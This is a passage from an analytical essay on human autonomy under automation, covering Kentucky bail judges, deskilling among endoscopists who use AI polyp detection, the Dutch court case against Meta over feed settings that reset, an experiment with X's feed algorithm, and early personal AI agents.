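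The remaining possibility is that judges slipped back into habit. A judge who has asked for the same sum on the same charge for ten years may follow a new rule while it is fresh and then return to the old figure, without forming any view of the score. Stevenson says that judges returned to their previous habits, and the gradual decline fits that description. So does the large variation between counties, since habits are often local. But case records can show only that bail went back towards its old pattern, not whether judges had thought about it. If each judge had reconsidered the policy at a different time, the curve would look much the same.

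Of the five conditions, the judges met those of real alternatives and ample power, since they could settle the matter with a few words. Their competence is doubtful if they resembled most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. Awareness is the condition on which the explanations differ. Every judge knew they had to set bail, but a judge acting from habit may not have noticed that they were also deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

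Better records could have helped explain why judges overrode the recommendations. HB 463 required a written order when a judge refused the $100-a-day credit, and the Kentucky Revised Statutes also required judges to document a refusal to release defendants on certain drug charges. For ordinary overrides, a remark on the phone was enough, and Albright notes that the court data don't record what judges and officers discussed. A useful record would include the recommendation the judge heard, the bail the judge already had in mind, and the fact that outweighed the recommendation. If the overrides were reasoned, those facts would differ from case to case, and judges would override more often where they were present. If the overrides came from a change of policy, the records should show when it changed, and perhaps the event or memo that prompted it. If they came from habit, the records would show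 the same two words on call after call, and the judge's own pre-2011 practice would predict bail amounts better than the facts do.

Judges can supply written reasons after they have already decided. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described using scores selectively, citing them to justify harsh decisions that eased other pressures on the court. An experiment would be harder to game. The court could regularly tell a random half of its judges how often they override the recommendation, and compare them with the rest. If the judges who were told moved back towards the recommendation, inattention would be a likely cause of the drift, although some might have changed because they disliked being watched. If they carried on as before, that would suggest the overrides were deliberate.

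Kentucky later began releasing people automatically after some low-level arrests, without bail or a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not change significantly. Automatic release stops judges from returning to old habits in these cases, but it also stops them from making reasoned exceptions.

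## Colonoscopy with and without AI: whether the skill to decide survives

Kentucky's judges kept setting bail throughout the reform, so they stayed in practice. But when software takes over part of a skilled task, people may become worse at doing the whole task alone. Researchers call this deskilling, and it threatens competence, one of the conditions for a deliberate choice. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because clinics routinely record how much doctors find.

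During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

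The AI analyses the same video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. The doctor still decides whether to remove the marked spot, so formally the software only advises. But a polyp has to be noticed before the doctor can decide whether to remove it, and the software now does part of the noticing.

### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the trial randomised which days the AI was on or off. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction,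 to give doctors time to get used to the system.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

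It is much less clear that the AI caused the fall. After the introduction, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether AI was used, but patients were not randomised between the periods before and after it, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

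Detection was also lower on the days with AI, when the same doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients. If the doctors had only come to rely on the AI, switching it on should have brought detection back to at least the old level. A change in the workload or the patients would be expected to lower the rate on both kinds of day. This is only weak evidence against the deskilling explanation, though, because the gap between AI days and the earlier period was not statistically significant after adjustment.

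Nearly two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors. Their combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Groups that start unusually high tend to drop back anyway, because part of the high rate was luck, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at those clinics.

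Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a very short time to unlearn what took decades to learn. They might instead have been looking less actively because they had become used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

### Replies and later studies

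In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as a better description. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is off or wrong. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a published reply, the Polish team called its own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

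A Japanese study had a different result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

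Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see growths that large, so Okumura's group thinks the two sets of patients probably differed. That seems the likelier explanation, though it also shows how much two groups can differ even after matching.

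The most informative follow-up comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

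| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors showed a significant change between the two periods without AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval makes a fall of more than about five points unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

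The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

### What the AI adds while it is on

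A clinic might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI finds enough extra adenomas. In two randomised trials described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A meta-analysis of 28 trials, summarised in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, found that AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and reduced missed adenomas by 55%.

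Most of the extra polyps found with AI are tiny. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, showed no significant increase in the detection rate with AI. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

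Deskilling would also make AI look more effective than it is. Trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI in the same period, so if working with AI makes doctors worse at detection without it, the comparison group already has a lower detection rate than it used to. In Poland, such a comparison would have shown a gain of about three points with AI, from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the rate had been higher before AI was introduced.

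As a rough calculation, suppose that the AI raises detection by 8.1 points, the average gain across 20 trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, and that having it around lowers unaided detection by the full six points. Detection would then be 2.1 points above the old level with the AI on and six points below it with the AI off. A clinic would have to use the AI in about 74% of its colonoscopies to keep detection at its old level, since 0.74 × 2.1 roughly equals 0.26 × 6. A clinic that used it every other day would find fewer adenomas than before. If there is no deskilling, any use of the AI raises the total.

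The Polish loss could matter even though it too seems to have consisted of minor growths, with the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy staying at about 0.06. Henry and East point out that the detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. If so, finding a few extra tiny adenomas with software may protect nobody, but a fall in a doctor's own rate could mean that the doctor is looking less carefully and will eventually miss something serious.

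### A theory of surrendered autonomy

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) centers on the distinction between attention and skill. "State bandwidth" is the attention a person is currently giving to judging matters independently, which rises and falls over minutes or hours. "Structural capacity" is the underlying skill, which people build through practice and lose over weeks to years. A doctor who has spent the morning waiting for the AI's boxes may need only a break and some deliberate effort to look properly again, but after ten years of doing this, she may need retraining.

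Their boldest claim is that as people delegate more, their unaided performance holds up fairly well for a time, then drops steeply beyond a "surrender threshold", where taking over becomes difficult. They say people past the threshold lose confidence in their own judgement, find uncertainty hard to bear and are reluctant to switch the help off.

Margondai and colleagues think the lost skill can be recovered. Memory researchers have known for over a century that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them, and the theory predicts the same for this skill. But relearning still takes time, which a pilot whose automation fails or a doctor in the middle of a procedure doesn't have.

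In the final stage of the process, they predict "preference inversion", in which people come to prefer their dependence. The term applies only to someone who wants to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and denies or plays down the loss. A doctor who leaves polyp-spotting to the AI because it is better at it, and who knows what she has given up, is delegating sensibly. If the prediction is correct, a legal right to take decisions back would be of little use to the people who had lost most, because they wouldn't want to use it.

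Margondai and colleagues offer a theory without new data, and nobody has yet tested the threshold or preference inversion. They describe a study that would follow similar people with and without AI over a long period and regularly have both groups work unaided. If performance fell in a straight line as delegation built up, the threshold idea would be wrong.

They add that the test has to look at individuals, because people would reach their thresholds at different times and the average of many sudden drops can look like a gradual decline. They are right about the statistics, but this requirement makes the theory hard to test in colonoscopy. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, researchers would need about 800 colonoscopies before the change and 800 after. The Norwegian doctors aimed for at least 100 in each phase.

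### Writing, calculators and AI

Margondai and colleagues raise the objection that fears about AI eroding human ability could be one more false alarm, and they give three reasons why AI is different. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Critics later had similar fears about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine, but human ability did not collapse.

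One proposed difference between AI and earlier tools is scope. Writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but AI can take over judgement. This is a fair point about general-purpose chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a polyp detector, which does one narrow job, much as a calculator does. Yet Margondai and colleagues treat the Polish study as their most direct evidence.

They also point to incentives, since companies design many AI products, unlike calculators, to keep people using them for as long as possible. That is a good reason to worry about consumer apps, but it has little bearing on a hospital device that runs for only part of a procedure.

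The reason they consider most fundamental is that a personalised AI system builds a model of its user while the user gets less practice. They concede that this doesn't apply to systems that retain nothing about their users. Where it does apply, it could explain why a system becomes more persuasive or harder to leave. It doesn't explain why a skill would fade faster, because skills fade from lack of practice, whatever the system has learned.

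A better answer to the objection is that losing a skill matters only where someone still needs it. Someone who has forgotten long division can nearly always find another calculator. Socrates may even have been right that readers would remember less, but they could go back to the book. Hospitals, however, rely on the endoscopist to notice what the AI misses, reject its false alarms and carry on when it is off.

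### Working alone after using AI

Experiments outside medicine can show cause and effect more firmly, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The chatbot users also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the others.

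The first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this filter. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

In the second experiment, most people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had a chatbot. But the participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect earlier differences between the two groups.

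Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed a random half of the groups to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The students mostly asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write the essay handed in better essays that day, but they no longer had an advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

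Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone who types "answer?" next to a fraction problem skips the practice the others get, while a student who asks how gene editing works may learn more from the reply than from another ten minutes of searching. Neither experiment shows an established skill declining, since the participants were learning or practising for less than an hour. These participants are more like trainee doctors than the experienced Polish ones.

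Programming is a case closer to professional work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and that those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to check AI-written code.

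### Keeping a return possible

The usual proposal is for people to work regularly without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. Margondai and colleagues recommend similar rotations for military and aerospace operators, and want organisations to track how well operators perform unaided as a measure of readiness, alongside the condition of equipment.

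The Polish clinics were already doing something like this by accident. The AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after its introduction, and unaided detection still fell. In Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not fall. So if the Polish effect is real, time without the AI may not be enough to preserve the skill. A doctor who misses a polyp on an AI-free day usually never finds out, and so can't learn from it. Practice would probably work better on recorded procedures with known polyps, where doctors could see what they had missed. This would also avoid any harm to patients from having the AI off.

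Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Margondai and colleagues describe a system in which a clinician enters a provisional diagnosis, and the software then shows where its output matches that diagnosis and where it differs. Experiments with related designs have reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, although users found them more effort and liked them less. Nobody has shown that such designs prevent a long-term loss of skill. They are also better suited to a scan that a doctor can study at leisure than to live video, where the box appears as the polyp comes into view.

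Clinics need separate figures for work with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, because a rising overall rate can hide a falling unaided one. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy now advises clinics to monitor detection before, during and after they introduce AI (position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). Without figures from before, a clinic can't tell later whether anything has been lost. Individual doctors do too few colonoscopies for a moderate decline to show up quickly in their own rates, which is another reason to test them on recordings. To overrule the software, they also need time and information as well as skill.

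Trainees are a harder problem than experienced doctors, who can relearn lost skills. A trainee who has always worked with AI may have no earlier skill to recover. The European statement requires basic competence in standard endoscopy before a doctor uses AI. Mori and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after they have learned to manage without it.

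## Choosing one's own news feed: the Dutch case against Meta and the experiment on X

Until January 2026, people in the Netherlands who switched off the personalised feed on Facebook or Instagram got it back as soon as they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued the platforms' owner, Meta, over this and won. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that leaving a personalised feed may not undo the influence it has already had.

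### Two kinds of feed

A feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens a social media app. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A profiled feed uses data about people's behaviour to predict which posts will hold the user's attention and puts those first, often including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Recommended Selves* (2026), citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that most of these systems base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

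Suppose Noor follows her sister, a local newspaper and a cycling club. Her chronological feed starts with the latest post from any of them. Her profiled feed might start with a stranger's video of a bicycle crash, because people with similar viewing habits watched it to the end. A photo from her sister may come tenth, or not appear at all.

Many people would still choose the profiled feed. Someone who follows 800 accounts can't read every post and may want software to pick out a few. Delegating that choice is sensible as long as the user can take it back.

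### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, concern that choice. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. A chronological feed would qualify, and so would a list of the day's most popular posts that is the same for everyone. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the duty also covers advertisements, because recommender systems select them too.

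Under Article 27(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform with several ways of ranking posts must let users select and change their preferred one "at any time". The setting for this must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranking happens, so one placed three menus deep would not comply.

Article 25 forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call these dark patterns. The Act's preamble covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect", so a claimant doesn't have to prove what the company intended. Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that EU data protection and consumer law already cover. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is separate and has its own test.

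The most important question in the Dutch case was whether the three articles imply that a platform must remember what a user chose, since none of them states this outright.

### The ruling of October 2025

According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo, and users who found it lost direct access to functions such as private messages. The app also opened with the profiled feed every time, whatever the user had picked before. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that Bits of Freedom and other European organisations first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court, using a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was to elect a parliament on 29 October.

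The court ruled on 2 October that Meta was breaking the law. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) and Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* set out its reasoning. Selecting the non-profiled feed takes an active step, so the court presumed that people who did it had generally thought about it. Moving from the home page to Reels, the section for short videos, involves no comparable step. The court therefore found it implausible that moving around the app "constitutes a deliberate choice to undo that selection". Because the app reset their selection, users had to keep choosing the non-profiled feed, which the court held to be incompatible with the wording of Article 27(3). The court also thought it plausible that this repetition caused "choice fatigue", so it classed the resetting as a dark pattern under Article 25.

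People tap things idly, so the presumption that users had thought about their selection is generous. The argument does not need it, because even an idle tap on "Following" is better evidence of which feed a person wants than reopening the app is.

A feed setting that resets can demand far more effort from users than one that lasts. If Noor opens Instagram ten times a day, she has to choose the chronological feed 3,650 times a year, not counting the times she loses it by looking at Reels. Meta could have answered that Article 27(3) only requires a switch that works at any time, and that its switch did. Resetting might even suit someone who picks the newest posts during a storm and may want the usual feed back the next day, but with a lasting setting that person would only have to tap once to go back. Of the five conditions for a deliberate choice, the old design most clearly denied Noor power,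 because she couldn't make her choice last.

The court gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders, which covered only users in the Netherlands:

- Persistence: Facebook and Instagram had to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when the user moved to another section, or closed and reopened the app or website.
- Access: Meta had to make the choice directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, in Instagram's Reels, and on Facebook's home page and Reels.

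For each day on which it failed to comply fully, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to a maximum of €5 million.

Meta's outside auditor, the accounting firm EY, had been satisfied with the same kind of switch. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the Digital Services Act, reports that EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible". At YouTube, EY also compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises these audits for overlooking how users experience the controls. An auditor who checks only that the switch exists and works would not notice that it later resets.

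### Too late for the election

Meta announced an appeal and argued that the matter was for the European Commission and other regulators, not national courts. It had also told the court that any measures should end with the election, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri takes these last two arguments together as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. That may be too strong, since lawyers often make fallback arguments that can be inconsistent with each other, but if the court had accepted both, Meta would never have had to change anything.

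On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta had asked for a month longer, saying that the changes affected the core of both platforms and that Apple and Google also had to approve new versions of the apps. Bits of Freedom wanted a quick temporary fix. The judges thought this would save little time and carry much greater risks, and they noted that the law also protects users' freedom to choose outside election periods. That is a fair reason for doing the work properly, but the election had been the main reason for hurrying, and people voted before Meta had to change anything.

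Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after the suspension ended. About 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing bugs. If this delay counts as a failure to comply fully, the daily penalties from 1 January to mid-March would total about €7 million, more than the original maximum.

### The appeal of March 2026

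By the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta had withdrawn its more fundamental objections. It therefore no longer contested in that appeal that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act, although it still disagreed and said it would argue the point in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that a claim to stop a continuing breach of users' freedom to gather information is urgent by nature, with or without an election.

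The court raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of penalties. Under the old maximum, penalties would have stopped accumulating after 50 days, which the judges considered too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller point of design. On Instagram's iPhone app, users reach the non-profiled feed through a small "v" next to the words "For You", and the group argued that people wouldn't understand it. The judges found it plausible enough that users know the symbol as a dropdown menu. But people may know what the symbol does without suspecting that it leads to a different kind of feed, and neither side seems to have tested this on users.

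Neither court ruled on whether Meta may remove features such as easy access to messages from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. Removing them affects whether users have a real alternative. If Noor has to give up convenient messaging to see posts in order of time, her return to the profiled feed is weak evidence of which ranking she prefers.

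In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reopen the facts. The case was still pending in late August, when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) announced that Meta seemed to be obeying both orders. The group was still in discussion about whether Meta had complied on time.

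Its staff had spent months testing the apps, and the account shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance with such an order. Meta released the changes in stages and often shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When a tester saw the old design, it could have been a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order.

Meta could bring back the old design if it wins at the Supreme Court. A win for Bits of Freedom could influence courts elsewhere in the EU because, according to the Dutch government's reply to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the ruling interprets existing European law and sets no stricter national standard. For now, users in other countries have the same legal rights but no court order requiring Meta to respect them. The Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against the largest platforms, has not issued an official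 interpretation of Article 27(3).

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A lasting switch gives users control over how the app orders posts from then on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence so far on whether it also frees them from the effects of the earlier feed. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the platform offered a profiled feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 85% said they did so always or most of the time. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

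At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one for each starting feed. In each, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to stay.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (1,206 people) | Effect of switching it off (3,759 people) |
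|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. The figures on followed accounts come from the roughly half of participants who shared their X usernames.

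When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, turning on the algorithm moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish that firmly.

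Switching the algorithm off moved the same combined measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. The group was three times as large, so the lack of a clear effect is not just a result of too little data. Based on the published figures, a shift back of more than about 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely, so the experiment would have detected anything close to a full reversal.

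### The accounts people go on following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts on the chronological feed and 11% on the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27% respectively. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

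People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these activists would still appear in it after the user had left the algorithm. In a small subset of participants, the researchers found that the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the mix of accounts they followed, so they apparently kept following the same ones.

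The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. At the end, only 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed any conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed and about 10% of long-standing users of the algorithm. That is probably too few people to fully explain why there was no reversal among the rest. Opinions may also last without daily posts to support them.

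A more basic limit is that the two results come from different people. The researchers switched the algorithm on for users who had earlier chosen the chronological feed and off for users who had been on the algorithmic one, but never on and then off for the same person. The experiment therefore does not show that someone whose views shifted during seven weeks on the algorithm would keep the new views after leaving it. People who had chosen a chronological feed might react more strongly to an algorithm than people who had accepted the default.

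Gauthier and colleagues tested this as far as their data allowed. The chronological users were a little older and better educated and used X more, but the difference remained when the researchers made the two groups alike on such traits. They acknowledge that it could still reflect something they did not measure, such as a desire for control. Researchers could test that explanation by moving chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, returning a random half of them to the chronological feed, and surveying everybody again some weeks later.

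An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram fits the same pattern. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. This doesn't establish that feed algorithms have little political influence, because the study only took the algorithm away from people who already had it. It therefore matches only the half of the X experiment in which the algorithm was switched off. It remains unknown whether switching Meta's algorithm on would have shifted anyone's views. X in 2023 also had a different owner, different content and a different algorithm from Meta's platforms in 2020.

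People who quit a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, and studies of quitting give some support to the idea that followed accounts matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

None of this proves that X manipulated anyone, since people also change their minds after reading a newspaper, and each participant decided whom to follow. But newspaper readers usually know their paper's leanings, while few users of X could have known that the algorithm showed them less than half as much news and more posts from activists. Noor might have followed different accounts if she had known.

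If the explanation is even partly right, Meta can obey both Dutch orders and still give users a chronological feed that its algorithm helped to fill. Neither order requires it, but the platform could give users back more of the decision by also helping them review the accounts they follow. It could show Noor which ones she had followed after seeing them in a recommended post, and let her drop any she no longer wanted.

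### What it would mean if few people switched

There seems to be no public figure for how many Dutch users have chosen the non-profiled feed since January 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have one for Europe either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to such a feed. The nearest available figure comes from the X experiment, where 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed. They were active American users on a paid survey panel, so the share among all users could well be lower. Still, the figure suggests more than negligible demand on a platform where the option has its own tab.

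Figures from before the Dutch changes would be especially misleading. Imagine 100 people who each open the app ten times a day, 20 of whom prefer the chronological feed. If the app resets their choice at every visit and they restore it on one visit in four, they will use the chronological feed on 50 visits out of 1,000. The company could truthfully report that the chronological feed accounts for 5% of visits, although 20% of users prefer it.

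Now that the setting lasts, low uptake would be better evidence that people prefer the profiled feed, but there could still be other explanations. Some users won't know that the little arrow leads to another feed. Others will stay with the default out of inertia, or try the alternative and miss their messages. Some may find the chronological feed dull because they chose the accounts in it years ago and have relied on recommendations ever since.

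Meta could separate these explanations fairly easily by asking a random group of users which feed they want, with neither selected in advance, and leaving the rest with the present default. If 25% of the first group chose the chronological feed and only 3% of the second group switched to it, most of the gap would be due to inertia or ignorance. If the figures were 4% and 3%, Meta would have a good case that its users like being profiled. Even then, it would be worth asking again after people had spent a few weeks with each feed, because many have never used a chronological one for long.

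Low uptake would also affect the two justifications for the right differently. The Amsterdam court defended the right partly on the grounds of each user's autonomy, and that argument holds even if few people use it, because Noor's choice is still her own even if her neighbours prefer the profiled feed. But the court also appealed to democratic processes such as elections. If 97% of users stay on the profiled feed, the option to switch can do very little for public debate, and lawmakers worried about that would have to regulate the profiled feed itself.

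The Commission has begun to move in that direction. In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, it criticised highly personalised recommendations for increasing users' urge to keep scrolling and putting their brains into "autopilot mode". In November the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

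## Chatbots and personal agents: decisions people hand over themselves

Chatbots and personal agents usually start work because someone has asked them to, whereas the feeds on Instagram and X rank posts for people who may never have asked for it. Suppose Leila has fallen out with her brother. She can ask a chatbot whether to accept his apology, then decide whether to write to him. Or she can tell an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on her behalf, to deal with his messages. Nothing happens after the chatbot gives its advice until she acts, so she has a chance to disagree, but she gets that chance with the agent only if its designers make it check with her first.

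Advice can become delegation if it is complete enough to copy. If the chatbot writes Leila's whole reply to her brother and she sends it unread, she has let the chatbot decide what to tell him.

### Agents at the end of 2026

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and extended them from ChatGPT's Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as proactive assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. For example, a Dot might find that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release of Dots as a move to compete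 with Muse, a rival assistant sold by Meta.

Since November, some American users have also been able to let a Dot shop for them. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. Some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites.

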